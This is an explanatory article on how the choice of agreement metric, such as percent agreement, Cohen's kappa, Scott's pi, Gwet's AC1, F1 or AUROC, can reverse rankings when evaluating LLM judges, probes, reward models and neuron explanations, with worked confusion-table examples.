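# How the choice of agreement metric changes conclusions in alignment research

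## What an agreement metric is and where alignment research uses one

An agreement metric is a formula that takes two sets of labels or scores for the same items and returns one number for how well they match. Many of these metrics come from medicine, psychology and the study of mass communication, where researchers needed to know whether a diagnostic test matched the diagnosis or whether two people coding the same interviews assigned the same codes. Alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems do what people intend, use them to decide whether a description of a neuron is right, whether a classifier can detect a property from a model's internal state, whether a language model can stand in for a human grader, and whether a learned reward matches what people prefer. The formulas measure different things, and two of them can rank the same candidates in opposite orders.

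### One set of verdicts, many numbers

Suppose a company wants to know how often its chatbot breaks a safety rule. Human reviewers read 1,000 of the chatbot's responses and find 50 violations. A second language model then reads the same responses and marks 100 as violations, including 40 of the reviewers' 50. A confusion table shows how the two sets of labels match, using four counts.

| | Model marks "violation" | Model marks "fine" | Total |
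|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers found a violation | 40 true positives (TP) | 10 false negatives (FN) | 50 |
| Reviewers found none | 60 false positives (FP) | 890 true negatives (TN) | 950 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The reviewers' verdicts are the reference labels here, meaning the labels a researcher treats as correct when scoring something. "Positive" means only that an item has the label of interest, so a violation is a positive. The base rate, or prevalence, is the share of items that are truly positive, which is 5% in this sample. Class imbalance means that the base rate is far from one half, so one label is much rarer than the other.

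All of the following numbers come from the same four counts, with N for the number of items.

| Metric | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement (accuracy) | (TP + TN) / N | 0.93 |
| Recall (sensitivity, true positive rate) | TP / (TP + FN) | 0.80 |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 0.06 |
| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | 0.94 |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 0.40 |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0.53 |
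| Balanced accuracy | (recall + specificity) / 2 | 0.87 |
| Youden's J | recall − false positive rate | 0.74 |
| Cohen's kappa | (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) | 0.500 |
| Scott's pi | same form, different expected agreement | 0.495 |
| Correlation | (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)] | 0.54 |

Someone who sees only the first row would conclude that the model is nearly as good as the reviewers, even though the precision shows that six of every ten alarms are false. Both figures are correct. They differ because the 890 true negatives make up most of the percent agreement but do not enter precision, recall or F1.

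Recall is the share of violations that the model caught, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless responses that it wrongly marked. Each uses one row of the confusion table. Precision uses a column, which mixes the two classes, so it depends on their proportion in the sample. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which lies closer to the smaller of the two. Balanced accuracy gives the 50 violations as much weight as the 950 harmless responses. Youden's J comes from diagnostic testing. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) points out that J is twice the balanced accuracy minus one, so the two always rank candidates alike.

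Kappa and pi correct for chance agreement. Two labellers who both choose "fine" most of the time will often agree by luck, so these metrics score the agreement expected by chance as zero. In the example, the reviewers label 5% of items "violation" and the model labels 10%. If their labels were independent, both would choose "violation" on 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005 of the items and "fine" on 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855, for an expected agreement of 0.86. The observed agreement is 0.93, which is 0.07 above chance out of a possible 0.14, so Cohen's kappa is 0.07 / 0.14 = 0.5.

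Scott's pi differs from kappa only in its expected agreement. It pools the two labellers' labels (150 "violation" labels among 2,000, or 7.5%) and assumes that both labellers use that common rate, which gives 0.075² + 0.925² = 0.861. The expected agreement under pi exceeds the one under kappa by half the squared difference between the two labellers' rates, so pi is lower than kappa whenever the rates differ. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) prefers pi for this reason. It argues that if a judge marks far more items than people do, that difference is part of the disagreement one wants to measure, and kappa's chance term adjusts it away. Both baselines are assumptions rather than facts about the data. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) points out that "chance" here always means a particular model of how labels would fall if the agreement of interest were absent.

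Krippendorff's alpha makes the same correction and is defined as one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It works for any number of labellers, for items that some of them skipped, and for graded scales, where a researcher can count a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. Alpha pools the labels, as pi does, and *Why Cohen's Kappa should be avoided as performance measure in classification* (Delgado and Tibau, 2019) describes pi as a special case of alpha. In the example, alpha and pi differ by less than 0.001. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) mistakenly equates alpha for two labellers and unordered categories with Cohen's kappa.

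Unless another kind is named, "correlation" means Pearson correlation, which is the covariance of two columns divided by the product of their standard deviations. For yes/no labels coded as 1 and 0, it reduces to the formula in the table, which machine-learning researchers call the Matthews correlation coefficient; Delgado and Tibau give the derivation. For graded scores, it measures whether two columns rise and fall together, which they can do without agreeing. For example, a grader who always gives two points more than a colleague correlates perfectly with that colleague, although their scores never match.

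The remaining two metrics apply when a system scores each item but nobody has set the threshold above which a score counts as "yes". AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random positive item scores higher than a random negative one, with ties counting half. AUPRC is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall as the threshold falls. For example, six items might be ranked, from highest score to lowest, as negative, positive, positive, negative, negative, negative. Each positive outranks three of the four negatives, so AUROC is 0.75. Precision is 1/2 at the first positive and 2/3 at the second, and the usual stepwise calculation averages these to give an AUPRC of 0.58.

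Adding a second copy of every negative next to the first leaves AUROC at 0.75, because each positive now outranks six of eight negatives. But the two precisions fall to 1/3 and 1/2, which lowers AUPRC to 0.42. A random scorer gets an AUROC of 0.5 whatever the base rate, but its AUPRC is about equal to the base rate. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) gives this AUPRC baseline as 0.09 when there are ten negatives to each positive. A reader therefore needs the base rate to tell whether an AUPRC of 0.42 is poor or excellent.

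### Four uses in alignment research

A neuron explanation is a short text that describes which inputs activate a neuron or other single unit of a network. To test one, researchers compare how strongly the unit activated on each input with whether the text fits that input. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, fit 19 published methods into this scheme. The judgments of fit may come from paid raters, a labelled dataset, a language model's guesses or the prompts that produced artificial inputs. By convention, a researcher can treat the activations as the truth and the text as a prediction of them, or treat the text's concept as the truth and the unit as a detector for it. Switching conventions swaps false positives with false negatives, so the same quantity can be called precision in one paper and recall in another.

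Positives are often very scarce in this work, especially for sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that split a model's activations into many components, only a few of which are active at a time. A few scores are standard. In simulation, a language model reads only the explanation and predicts the unit's activation on every token (a word or piece of a word), and the score is the correlation with the real activations. In detection, the language model judges whether a whole passage fits the explanation, and in fuzzing, whether certain marked tokens do. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) scores detection and fuzzing by balanced accuracy, whereas *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) uses AUROC. When the language model answers only yes or no, AUROC with ties counted as half equals balanced accuracy. Van der Ben and colleagues also use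 purity, a form of AUPRC that measures whether a unit's strongest activations fall on the concept.

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property from a model's internal activations. Researchers compare its score for each input with a label, which may come from an existing dataset or from checking what the model did next. In *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026), for example, the positives are cases in which a language model called an external tool incorrectly. Positives are as rare as the failure the probe should catch, and this has influenced which metrics researchers report. *Why2Speak* (2026), which probes for a model's decision to join a conversation or stay silent, uses AUROC as its main metric and balanced accuracy as a secondary one, because a probe that always gives the more common answer already has high accuracy. The tool-calling study reports AUROC along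 with AUPRC divided by the base rate. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) reports AUROC and recall.

A model judge is a language model that grades or labels the outputs of other models, as in the chatbot example. Practitioners compare its verdicts with human verdicts on a sample they call a golden set. Collot and colleagues explain that these sets are seldom balanced because nobody knows the labels while collecting the responses, and rare behaviours such as safety violations are hard to find. In one of the sets they describe, about one response in twelve is a violation. Practitioners usually measure agreement with percent agreement and chance-corrected metrics, often together. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports alpha, kappa and percent agreement side by side, because the first two can be low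 or unstable when nearly every label is "no". Collot and colleagues recommend balanced accuracy instead, because the judge is used to compare models. If a judge has a fixed recall and false positive rate, the difference it measures between two chatbots' violation rates is the true difference multiplied by J, so the judge with the highest J shrinks the difference least.

A reward model scores outputs to provide the training signal for another model, called the policy. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual way to train a reward model. Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. Training then fits a score r so that the probability of preferring response A to response B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If A scores one point higher than B, the probability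 that A is preferred is 73%. Training treats the annotators' choices as correct, but Buyl and colleagues stress that annotators have a lot of latitude when they have to weigh accuracy against reassurance or caution.

The usual metric for reward models is ranking accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the model scores the preferred output highest. Class imbalance is rarely a problem here, because every pair has one winner and the order of the two responses is arbitrary. Collot and colleagues accept plain accuracy for pairwise comparisons for this reason. Ranking accuracy ignores the margin, so a lead of 0.01 counts as much as a lead of 5, even though a policy in training receives the scores themselves.

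### What counts as a reversal

Precision can be 0.40 while percent agreement is 0.93 because the two metrics measure different things. This becomes a problem when the choice of metric changes a decision. A reversal occurs when two metrics computed on the same data rank two candidates in opposite orders or put one candidate on opposite sides of a pass mark.

The chatbot example contains both kinds of reversal. A program that marks every response "fine" agrees with the reviewers on 950 of 1,000 items. It scores higher than the model judge on percent agreement (0.95 to 0.93) but lower on balanced accuracy (0.50 to 0.87). The second kind of reversal involves pass marks. Researchers who code texts commonly rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.8 and discard data below 0.667. The model judge would pass a 90% threshold for percent agreement but miss both thresholds for alpha. This kind of reversal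 depends on the formulas and also on where the thresholds are set, which is a matter of convention.

### Formula, sample and reference labels

The definition requires the same data because two published scores can differ for reasons unrelated to the formula. Any agreement figure depends on three choices, and researchers often make all three at once.

The formula is the most visible part of an agreement metric, but its name does not always identify it. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes the explanation score of SAEBench, a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, as the "average precision" of a judge's predictions. But the equation beneath that description computes accuracy, the share of predictions that are correct.

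The sample is the set of items on which a researcher computes the formula, and it fixes the base rate. Suppose the company had tested the same model judge on 500 violations and 500 harmless responses, and that the judge kept its recall of 0.80 and its false positive rate of 0.06. Balanced accuracy and J would stay where they were. Precision would go from 0.40 to 0.93, F1 from 0.53 to 0.86 and kappa from 0.50 to 0.74, while percent agreement would fall from 0.93 to 0.87. The judge is no better and no worse than before. The link between precision and the base rate φ is

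precision = recall × φ / (recall × φ + false positive rate × (1 − φ)).

Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*, note that the base rate of a test set is often arbitrary. In a medical dataset, it depends on how many patients the doctors had and how many healthy controls someone recruited. Base rates in alignment datasets can be arbitrary too. Chen describes fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia, a public website for inspecting the units of language models. These runs show the scorer twenty passages on which the unit is active and five on which it is not, so 80% of the items are positive even though the unit may be inactive on nearly all ordinary text. Two samples with the same base rate can still differ in difficulty, so van der Ben and colleagues vary the source of the text and the random draw of examples separately.

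The reference labels are the third choice. People rarely agree on everything, so researchers often combine several ratings of an item into one pooled label by taking the majority, median or mean. Thakur and colleagues had model judges mark answers to trivia questions, and took the majority vote of three people as the reference label on a sample of 1,200 answers. The three were so close to the majority that more votes seemed unnecessary, so the team used one person per answer after that. The pooling rule matters more on contested material. Suppose three reviewers had read the chatbot's responses and a majority vote produced the 50 violations. Suppose also that only one reviewer objected to each of ten other responses, and that the model judge marked all ten as violations. If one objection is enough to make a response a violation, those ten false positives become true positives. Precision rises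 from 0.40 to 0.50 and recall from 0.80 to 0.83, with no change to the formula, the responses or the judge's verdicts.

The reference can be another model rather than a person. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) checks its model judge on 100 sentence completions against a second model judge from a different company. High agreement would show that the two models grade alike, but not that either grades as a person would.

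### How researchers study reversals

Researchers have several kinds of evidence about how much the choice of metric matters, and some support stronger conclusions than others. Mathematical analysis can prove that two metrics must disagree under stated conditions, but it cannot establish how often research meets those conditions. In a corrupted-label test, researchers deliberately introduce errors into labels they know are correct and check whether the score drops. If the score does not drop, the metric cannot detect that kind of error. Even if it does drop, the metric may have other faults.

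Re-scoring applies several metrics to existing verdicts. It is the most direct way to show that a reversal happened in real data, and the result holds for those data. Simulations generate thousands of artificial judges to estimate how often reversals happen, but these estimates depend on the error rates the researcher assumed. Only training runs can show whether the reward model with the better score also produces the better policy, but they are expensive, so researchers can compare only a limited number. Surveys of published papers count which metrics authors report and omit. These counts show how much of the literature would be open to a reversal, but checking whether a given paper's conclusion would reverse requires its confusion table, if the paper includes one.

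## Mathematical analysis of when two metrics disagree

Some pairs of metrics can never produce a reversal, because one metric is an increasing function of the other. Intersection-over-union (IoU), which researchers sometimes use to match neurons with concepts, is the number of true positives divided by the number of items that at least one of the two labels marks positive, TP / (TP + FP + FN). F1 uses the same three counts, and IoU = F1 / (2 − F1). IoU therefore rises with F1, so when each score comes from a single confusion table, the explanation with the higher F1 also has the higher IoU. Balanced accuracy and Youden's J never conflict for the same reason.

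### The rank-consistency theorem

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues proved in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025) that two metrics without such a relationship can conflict. They studied model judges on questions where people reasonably disagree, such as whether a comment is toxic, so some of their metrics compare a judge with the full spread of human ratings instead of a pooled label. Each metric averages the judge's scores across items. For hit rate, the judge scores 1 on an item if its most likely label is also the most common human label and 0 otherwise, so the average is percent agreement with the majority.

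Two metrics are rank consistent if they order every possible pair of judges the same way on every possible set of items. If one metric ties two judges and the other does not, that counts as an inconsistency. The theorem is that two metrics are rank consistent only if one is a monotone transformation of the other.

Guerdan and colleagues build their proof from a single item. If no increasing function links the two metrics, there is an item on which judge Z beats judge W under one metric and loses under the other. In a dataset containing only copies of this item, each judge's average score equals its score on the item, so the two metrics rank Z and W in opposite orders on the whole dataset.

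To show that two metrics can conflict, then, one only has to find such an item. Take hit rate and Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far a judge's probabilities lie from the human ones and is zero for a perfect match. Suppose that 60% of people choose the first of three options, 30% the second and 10% the third. Judge Z gives the options probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and judge W gives them 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. Z has the better hit rate, because its top option is the people's top option and W's is not. But W has the lower divergence, 0.09 against 0.16. (Guerdan and colleagues print W's first two probabilities the other way round, which would give both judges a hit rate of 1. Swapping them repairs the example.)

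The one-item proof covers only metrics that average item scores. Kappa, F1 and correlation are instead computed from the counts in a confusion table, and kappa is undefined for a single item that both labellers mark "yes", because its formula gives zero divided by zero. For these metrics, a counterexample must be a pair of confusion tables with the same number of actual positives and the same number of actual negatives.

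The theorem also gives a necessary condition, which may not be sufficient. Squared error increases with absolute error on every item, but their averages can rank two judges differently. A judge that misses by 2 points on each of two items has a mean absolute error of 2 and a mean squared error of 4. A judge that misses by 0 and 3 has a lower mean absolute error (1.5) but a higher mean squared error (4.5). F1 and IoU can also conflict when researchers average them over many neurons. If one explanation method gets F1 scores of 0.50 and 0.50 on two neurons and another gets 0 and 0.95, the first has the higher mean F1 (0.50 vs. 0.48) and the second has the higher mean IoU (0.45 vs. 0.33).

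In another example from Guerdan and colleagues, raters must pick one label even when they find two acceptable. Suppose 40% of raters accept only "toxic", 50% accept only "fine", and 10% accept both but pick "fine" when they must choose, so their choices split 40–60 between "toxic" and "fine". Judge W has the same mix of accepted labels but picks "toxic" when both are acceptable, so its choices split 50–50. Judge Z accepts only "fine" 60% of the time and both labels 40% of the time, and it also picks "toxic" when both are acceptable, so its choices split 40–60. Z therefore looks perfect and W slightly worse when judges are scored by divergence from the human choices.

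If the researchers had let everyone mark all acceptable labels, they would have found that 50% of people accept "toxic" and 60% accept "fine". W's rates are identical, while Z's are 40% and 100%, so W now looks like a perfect match. No formula applied to the forced choices alone could have shown that W was the better match. This is not strictly a reversal, because the second comparison needs a different kind of reference label.

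### Two judges, 1,000 responses

Collot and colleagues compared two real model judges on a golden set of 1,000 responses, 83 of them violations.

| | True positives | False positives | True negatives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 63 | 133 | 784 | 20 |
| Judge B | 47 | 69 | 848 | 36 |

Judge A finds 16 more violations than judge B and raises 64 more false alarms. The next table gives their scores. Collot and colleagues do not report kappa, correlation or IoU, but these can be calculated from the counts. The last column gives the base rates at which A would score higher if each judge's recall and false positive rate stayed the same.

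| Metric | Judge A | Judge B | Higher score | A scores higher when the base rate is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.759 | 0.566 | A | anything |
| Precision | 0.321 | 0.405 | B | never |
| Percent agreement (accuracy) | 0.847 | 0.895 | B | above 26.6% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.379 | 0.416 | B | above 14.5% |
| F1 | 0.452 | 0.472 | B | above 11.5% |
| IoU | 0.292 | 0.309 | B | above 11.5% |
| Correlation | 0.427 | 0.423 | A | above 7.0% |
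| Balanced accuracy | 0.807 | 0.746 | A | anything |
| Youden's J | 0.614 | 0.491 | A | anything |

The metrics differ in how many false alarms they treat as equal to one missed violation. A raises 64 more false alarms than B and finds 16 more violations, which is four extra false alarms for each extra violation found. Accuracy counts all errors equally, so B scores higher. With 917 harmless responses and 83 violations, balanced accuracy counts one missed violation as much as about 11 false alarms, so A scores higher.

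Kappa and correlation rank the judges differently because they scale covariance differently. If each label is coded as 1 or 0, correlation divides the covariance of judge and reference by the geometric mean of their variances. Kappa divides it by the arithmetic mean of the variances plus half the squared difference between the shares of items that each labeller marks positive. There are only 83 violations, but Judge A marks 196 responses as violations and Judge B marks 116. Kappa penalizes this overcounting through the squared difference, which is larger for A, while correlation has no such term.

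Which judge is better depends on what it is used for. Collot and colleagues choose A because they want to compare violation rates between chatbots. A company that pays someone to read every alarm might choose B, since its reviewer would read 116 responses to find 47 violations, rather than 196 to find 63 with A.

### What happens when the base rate changes

Accuracy is a weighted average of recall and specificity, with the base rate φ as the weight:

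accuracy = φ × recall + (1 − φ) × specificity.

At a base rate of 8.3%, specificity gets almost 92% of the weight in accuracy, and B has the better specificity. A's recall is higher by 0.193 and its specificity is lower by 0.070, so the two judges have equal accuracy when 0.193φ = 0.070(1 − φ), which gives a base rate of φ = 26.6%. Above that rate, A would have the higher accuracy. Balanced accuracy weights recall and specificity equally, so it equals the accuracy a judge would have on an evenly split sample.

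The same calculation for the other metrics gives the rest of the column. The table contains four different switching points between base rates of 7% and 27%, so a researcher who picked the metric and the sample independently could find that either A or B scores higher. At a base rate of 10%, correlation is higher for A, but F1, kappa and accuracy are higher for B. At 13%, F1 is higher for A, but kappa is still higher for B.

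Recall, the false positive rate, specificity, J, balanced accuracy and AUROC do not depend on the base rate. Precision, F1, IoU, kappa, pi, correlation and AUPRC do. Accuracy depends on it unless recall equals specificity. Judge A's kappa, for example, would fall from 0.61 on an evenly split sample, where kappa equals J, to 0.08 at a base rate of 1%.

These calculations assume that recall and the false positive rate stay the same when the base rate changes. That is true if a researcher randomly discards harmless responses from a sample. It may be false if the researcher adds violations by writing blatant ones, because a judge will probably catch more of those, which would also change balanced accuracy.

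### High agreement with a low kappa

Percent agreement can be high while kappa is low, which statisticians call the kappa paradox. Feinstein and Cicchetti described it in 1990. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, tested several agreement metrics on artificial tables of 100 items. The second and third rows below are two of those tables, and the first row is an evenly split table for comparison.

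| Both say yes | They disagree | Both say no | Percent agreement | Expected agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 10 | 45 | 0.90 | 0.500 | 0.80 |
| 85 | 10 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.820 | 0.44 |
| 90 | 10 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.905 | −0.05 |

Each row has five disagreements in each direction. In the second row, both raters say yes 90% of the time, so they would agree on 82 of 100 items even if their labels were unrelated. The observed agreement exceeds that by 8 points out of a possible 18, which gives a kappa of 0.44. A researcher who required a kappa of at least 0.8 would accept the first pair of raters and reject the second, although both pairs have the same percent agreement.

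This can happen even when the raters are equally skilled in every row. Gwet (2002), in *Inter-Rater Reliability*, calculated agreement and kappa for two raters who each have a recall and a specificity of 0.9 and make their errors independently. They agree on 82% of items whatever the base rate, but their kappa falls from 0.64 when half the items are positive to 0.39 at a base rate of 10%, 0.25 at 5% and 0.07 at 1%.

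A formula from Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, explains the decline. If α is the recall and specificity of both raters, it simplifies to

kappa = (2α − 1)² φ(1 − φ) / [(2α − 1)² φ(1 − φ) + α(1 − α)].

The denominator is the total variance of one rater's labels. Its first term is the variance from real differences between the items, and α(1 − α) is the variance from mistakes. So in this model kappa is the share of the variance that comes from real differences. As positives become rarer, the items differ less from one another, but the raters still make mistakes at the same rate.

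### Gwet's AC1 and the case for kappa

Gwet thought that two accurate raters should not score near zero just because the trait is rare, so he proposed another coefficient, AC1. It has the same form as kappa but calculates expected agreement from a different model of chance. Kappa's model treats the two raters' labels as statistically independent, whereas Gwet's assumes that raters guess on an unknown share of the items and label the rest correctly.

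Chance agreement is then the probability that at least one rater guesses and the two agree. If a guess is like a fair coin toss, the raters agree in half of the cases where at least one guesses. Nobody can observe how often the raters guess, so Gwet approximates it by 4p(1 − p), where p is the average of the two yes-rates. This is the variance of the labels divided by its maximum possible value. Gwet reasons that when a trait is very rare or very common, raters who split their labels evenly must be guessing a lot. Multiplying by one half gives an expected chance agreement of 2p(1 − p), which never exceeds 0.5.

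For the three pairs of raters in the table above, AC1 is 0.80, 0.88 and 0.89. For Gwet's raters with a recall and specificity of 0.9, AC1 rises from 0.64 at an even split to 0.78 at a base rate of 1%. In *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis*, Mohtadi and Demartini (2026) compared language models' and people's judgments of whether documents are relevant to a search query. They grouped similar query–document pairs into clusters, and in many clusters nearly all the labels were the same. Kappa fell towards zero in those clusters while AC1 continued to vary, so they chose AC1 as their main metric.

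However, two raters can have a high AC1 even if their labels are unrelated. Vach and Gerke (2023) point out in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa* that AC1's term for chance agreement, 2p(1 − p), is the probability that two unrelated raters with the same yes-rate p will disagree. As the labels become more lopsided, this probability falls while the expected agreement used in kappa rises, so the two metrics move in opposite directions. Two raters who each say yes to a random 95% of items will have an AC1 of about 0.89 and a kappa of about zero.

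Vach and Gerke also give a worst case, in which two raters each say yes to 90 of 100 items but never reject the same item. They agree on 80 items, the fewest possible with those yes-rates. Kappa is −0.11 and AC1 is 0.76. AC1 could be misleadingly high in the same way in the clusters where Mohtadi and Demartini found it more informative, because a judge that almost always answered "not relevant", regardless of the document, would still score well on it there.

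The dispute is partly about what an agreement metric should estimate. Gwet argues that AC1 has less bias than kappa, where bias is the distance from a "true" reliability that excludes all agreement involving a guess. Suppose each rater guesses on a fifth of the items, which gives a recall and specificity of 0.9. At least one rater guesses on 36% of items, and the raters agree on half of those, so the true reliability is (0.82 − 0.18) / (1 − 0.18) = 0.78. AC1 approaches this value when positives are very rare or very common, but gives only 0.64 at an even split, where AC1's approximation treats every item as a guess. Vach and Gerke reply that AC1 is unsurprisingly closer to this target, because the target comes from the model behind AC1.

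AC1's assumption that undecided reviewers choose by coin toss is questionable for safety labels. A reviewer who cannot decide about a response but knows that violations are rare will probably mark it "fine". Two reviewers who do this will often agree on responses that neither has assessed properly, and AC1 will count most of that agreement as genuine.

The low kappa can also be defended directly. Take 1,000 responses with 10 violations and two raters who each have a recall and specificity of 0.9. Each rater marks about 108 responses as violations, and 99 of those are mistakes. When one rater marks a violation, the other agrees only one time in six. Even among the 18 or so responses that both mark, fewer than half are violations. Kappa is 0.07, which is a good reason for caution about relying on these "violation" labels. The raters still have a recall of 0.9, which kappa does not show. The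 low kappa reflects how little evidence a sample with ten violations and this many errors provides about the rare class.

AC1 can also change which judge is chosen. In the example from Collot and colleagues, AC1 is 0.80 for judge A and 0.87 for judge B, and B stays ahead until the base rate reaches about 32%. Percent agreement switches to A at 27%, so AC1 favours the judge that does better on the common class over a wider range of base rates.

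Researchers also tend to interpret AC1 with the scale that Landis and Koch made for kappa. According to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, the scale labels values from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and values of 0.81 or more "almost perfect", and Landis and Koch acknowledged that the boundaries were arbitrary. The raters who both say yes 90% of the time have moderate agreement by kappa (0.44) and almost perfect agreement by AC1 (0.88). Vach and Gerke object to using the scale for AC1 because AC1 is usually larger than kappa.

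Another response to the paradox is to rescale percent agreement to 2 × agreement − 1, which statisticians call the prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa. It does not fall when labels become lopsided. But because it is an increasing function of percent agreement, it ranks candidates in the same order and has the same weakness when violations are rare.

Cicchetti and Feinstein suggested reporting agreement separately for each class. Positive agreement is twice the number of items both raters marked yes, divided by the total number of yeses from both raters, which is the formula for F1. Negative agreement is the same calculation for the noes. For the raters with a kappa of 0.44, positive agreement is 0.94 and negative agreement is 0.50. These raters are reliable on the common label and poor on the rare one, which neither the kappa nor the raw agreement of 0.88 shows by itself.

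### Kappa and pi when yes-rates differ

Pi falls below kappa when two labellers say yes at different rates, and the gap can be wide enough to change a ranking. Suppose 30 of 100 responses are violations. Judge C marks 70 responses as violations, including all 30 actual violations. Judge D marks 30 responses, of which 14 are actual violations.

| | Judge C | Judge D |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-rate | 0.70 | 0.30 |
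| Percent agreement | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Scott's pi | 0.20 | 0.24 |

For judge C, kappa's expected agreement is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, so kappa is 0.18 / 0.58 = 0.31. Pi uses the average yes-rate of 50% for both labellers, which raises expected agreement to 0.50, so pi is 0.10 / 0.50 = 0.20. Judge D has the same yes-rate as the reference, so its kappa and pi are equal. C therefore scores higher than D on kappa but lower on pi.

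One argument for kappa here is that C does as well as its yes-rate allows, since a judge with a yes-rate of 70% cannot agree with this reference on more than 60% of items. A stricter threshold might make C an excellent judge. But C marks more than twice as many violations as there are, which is the kind of error for which Thakur and colleagues prefer pi. This error matters most if the company plans to publish C's violation rate.

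Pi does not remove the effect entirely. Gwet's 2002 paper compares two pairs of raters, each agreeing on 60 items out of 100. One pair has similar yes-rates, 60% and 70%, and the other has very different ones, 60% and 30%. Kappa is higher for the different pair (0.26) than for the similar pair (0.13), and so is pi (0.19 and 0.12). AC1 is higher for the similar pair (0.27) than for the different pair (0.21), as Gwet expected. Feinstein and Cicchetti had described the effect, in which raters can score higher because their yes-rates differ, as a second paradox of kappa.

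In many studies, the choice between kappa and pi will not matter. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel et al., 2025) used pi to test ways of grading a language model's answers to mathematics problems. Multiple-choice grading had a pi of only 0.26 against the correct grades, while a small language model that compared each free-form answer with a reference answer reached 0.97. About 85% of the errors in multiple-choice grading were false positives, so it marked answers correct too often, and its kappa would have been higher than its pi. But with that share of false positives and a pi of 0.26, kappa could not have exceeded about 0.31, so the two methods would still have ranked in the same order.

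### How far the proofs go

The proof of the rank-consistency theorem needs only an imaginary dataset of one repeated item, so it doesn't show how likely two judges in an actual study are to conflict. If one judge has a higher recall than another and a lower false positive rate on the same data, it scores higher on every metric in the table for judges A and B, and on pi and AC1 as well. A reversal among these metrics can therefore happen only when one judge finds more violations and also raises more false alarms. Anyone with both confusion tables can check for this trade-off before choosing a metric. If it exists, the number of extra false alarms per extra violation found shows how much the decision depends on how serious each error is.

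The proofs also assume that every score is exact, but a golden set is only a sample. Judge A's correlation is 0.427 and judge B's is 0.423. If A had missed one more of the golden set's 83 violations, its correlation would have been 0.419, below B's.

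## Tests with corrupted labels for explanations of neurons

Corrupted-label tests give some evidence about which metric to use, which a proof that two metrics can disagree does not. Oikarinen and colleagues ran two such tests on 18 metrics for scoring neuron explanations. Five passed both, eleven failed at least one, and two were borderline.

### The "pets" neuron

Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate explanation scoring with six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. An imaginary neuron activates only on the dogs and the cat, so the right explanation is "pet".

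They treat the activations as the ground truth, so recall is the share of activating images that fit the explanation, and precision is the share of fitting images that activate the neuron. The next table gives their scores for four explanations, along with balanced accuracies calculated from the same counts.

| Explanation | Recall | Precision | IoU | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
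| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Recall is 1 for both "pet" and "animal", because every image that activates the neuron shows an animal. Precision is 1 for both "pet" and "dog", because every dog activates the neuron. IoU and balanced accuracy both reach 1 only for "pet", but IoU ranks "animal" above "cat", while balanced accuracy does the reverse.

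The weakness of recall matters because many studies measure only that. Researchers often show people the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly and ask whether those inputs fit the explanation. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that this measures recall, so for a neuron that responds to pets, "animal" would score as well as "pet".

### Deleting and doubling labels

The two tests generalize the "dog" and "animal" examples into ways of corrupting labels. Both start with a neuron and the labels of its correct concept.

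In the missing-labels test, each positive label becomes negative with probability one half, which simulates an explanation that is too narrow. In the extra-labels test, all the positive labels stay, and enough randomly chosen negatives become positive to roughly double the number of positives. If 10 of 1,000 inputs fit the concept, for example, each of the other 990 becomes positive with probability 10/990. This simulates an explanation that is too broad.

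Oikarinen and colleagues rescale each metric to run from 0 to 1 and compute it before and after corrupting the labels. A metric succeeds on a neuron if the score drops by more than 0.001. It passes if it succeeds on more than 90% of neurons in both tests, for real and for simulated neurons.

The real units come from eight settings. They include output and hidden neurons of image classifiers, units that detect bird features such as wing colour, and output neurons that the language model GPT-2 uses to predict common tokens. Each simulated neuron matches its concept perfectly and activates on 49.9%, 10%, 1%, 0.1% or 0.01% of inputs. The next table gives average success rates for the main metrics.

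| Metric | Missing labels, real | Missing labels, simulated | Extra labels, real | Extra labels, simulated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% | pass |
| Cosine similarity | 99% | 100% | 99% | 100% | pass |
| AUPRC | 96% | 100% | 99% | 100% | pass |
| F1 | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% | pass |
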